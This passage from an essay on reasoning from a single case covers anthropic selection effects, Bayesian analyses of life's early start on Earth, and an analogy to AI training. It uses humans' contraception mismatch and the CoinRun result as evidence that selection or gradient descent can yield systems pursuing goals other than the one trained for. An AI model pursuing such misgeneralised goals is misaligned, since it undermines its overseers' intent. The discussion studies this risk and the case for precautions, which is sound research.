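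What human survival can show depends on the choice between these two assumptions. Suppose 90% of intelligent species survive long enough to study their origins if their drives usually serve fitness well, and 30% if their drives usually serve it badly. Under the first assumption, survival has a likelihood ratio of 1, because every species that asks the question has survived. Adding the second assumption gives a ratio of 90/30, or 3.

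Brewer and colleagues reach conclusions close to those of the first approach. They show that if Alice counts her existence as evidence without also treating herself as one of many possible observers, one reasonable-looking prior makes her 99.9% sure, from inside her cell, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They think this is far too much to conclude from merely existing, and that she can learn little from it except that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer.

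Their work also raises a problem for using population as evidence. They argue that we should treat ourselves as sampled from individuals, so we are more likely to find ourselves in a civilisation with more people. If there were ten intelligent species, nine with 10 million members each and one with 8 billion, about 99% of all individuals would belong to the largest. Nearly everyone would see a thriving species, even though nine species in ten had stayed small.

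Contraception is less affected, because people who wanted above all to spread their genes could also have survived and studied evolution. Being observers therefore did not guarantee that we would find the mismatch.

### The single origin of life

Astronomers have a similar problem when they ask how common life is. They know of only one planet where life began, and they live on it. Life began early there, and many people have taken this as a sign that it begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how strong this evidence is.

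If life starts easily, it will almost certainly start early. If it hardly ever starts, then on the rare planet where it does, it is about equally likely to start at any time within the available window. That window has to close early enough for intelligent observers to evolve afterwards. The likelihood ratio in favour of easy life is therefore roughly

time available for life to start ÷ time it took to start

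Under optimistic assumptions, life had 3 billion years in which to arise and took 0.2 billion, a ratio of 15. Under conservative assumptions, it had 0.9 billion years and took 0.8 billion, a ratio of only 1.1.

Spiegel and Turner then combined the evidence with three priors. One treated all rates at which life might start as equally likely, which strongly favours high rates, and led to the conclusion that life starts easily. Another treated all average waiting times as equally likely, which favours low rates, and led to the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions came almost entirely from the priors.

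Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, also treated the time that intelligence needs to evolve as unknown. In Earth's one history, the earliest undisputed fossils favoured a fast start to life by at least 2.8 to 1, while the late arrival of intelligence slightly favoured the view that intelligence is rare, by 3 to 2.

A single case can become more informative if people learn more about it. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. For early dates like this, the minimum odds in favour of life starting quickly are T ÷ 2t, where T is how long the Earth remains habitable and t is the time before the first evidence of life. With T at 5.3 billion years and t at about 0.2 billion, the odds are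 13 to 1. When the first evidence was fossils 3.7 billion years old, the odds were only 3.8 to 1.

Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that planets like Earth may be rare. Odds of 13 to 1 don't remove the influence of the prior, since someone who had given a fast start a probability of 1% would raise it only to about 12%. Brewer concluded in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that life's early start was compatible with life having begun only once in the history of the universe. The 2026 analysis by Brewer and colleagues still doesn't rule out that life is very rare.

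Others think this reasoning gives too little weight to the fact that life exists on Earth at all. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, when Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its kind. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) illustrates the idea with a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. The tosses are still evidence that the coin is biased, even though we already know the results.

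A known fact can be evidence, as in the coin comparison, though the comparison isn't perfect because a person watching a coin would still be there if it landed tails. Contraception can be evidence too, provided the prior describes what a person would have believed without knowing how humans turned out. Someone whose 0.5 already takes human history into account can't update on that history again.

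Astronomers can calculate how probable an early start to life would be under each hypothesis, because they have a simple model of random events in time. Nobody has a comparable model of how selection produces goals, so the 0.9 and 0.3 in the AI calculation are still guesses, and learning more about human history won't replace them with measurements.

Spiegel and Turner think a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than the first, because our existence guaranteed that we would find life on Earth but not on Mars. Trained networks are the closest equivalent in AI. They arose through a different process from the biological case, and people would have been there to study them whatever goals they had learned. A second origin helps only if life arises at the same rate on both planets, just as results from today's networks help only if later systems share the mechanism.

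### When one case is enough

Anyone who believes that selecting minds by results can never produce a mind that pursues something else must give the human outcome a probability of zero. One clear case refutes that belief, regardless of how typical it is or how it was chosen. CoinRun refutes the narrower belief that gradient descent can never do this.

A small update can also matter when the stakes are high and there is little direct evidence, as with AI systems far more capable than today's. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if H is true. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of H is above 0.1%. A person who starts at 0.05% and accepts r = 0.8 should move to about 0.12%, which is enough to change the decision.

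A person who starts at 50% should take the same precaution with or without the human case. Moving to 55% would change their decision only about a much more expensive measure, such as one that costs 520 units to prevent the same loss. High stakes can make a small change in probability worth acting on, but they don't make the evidence stronger.
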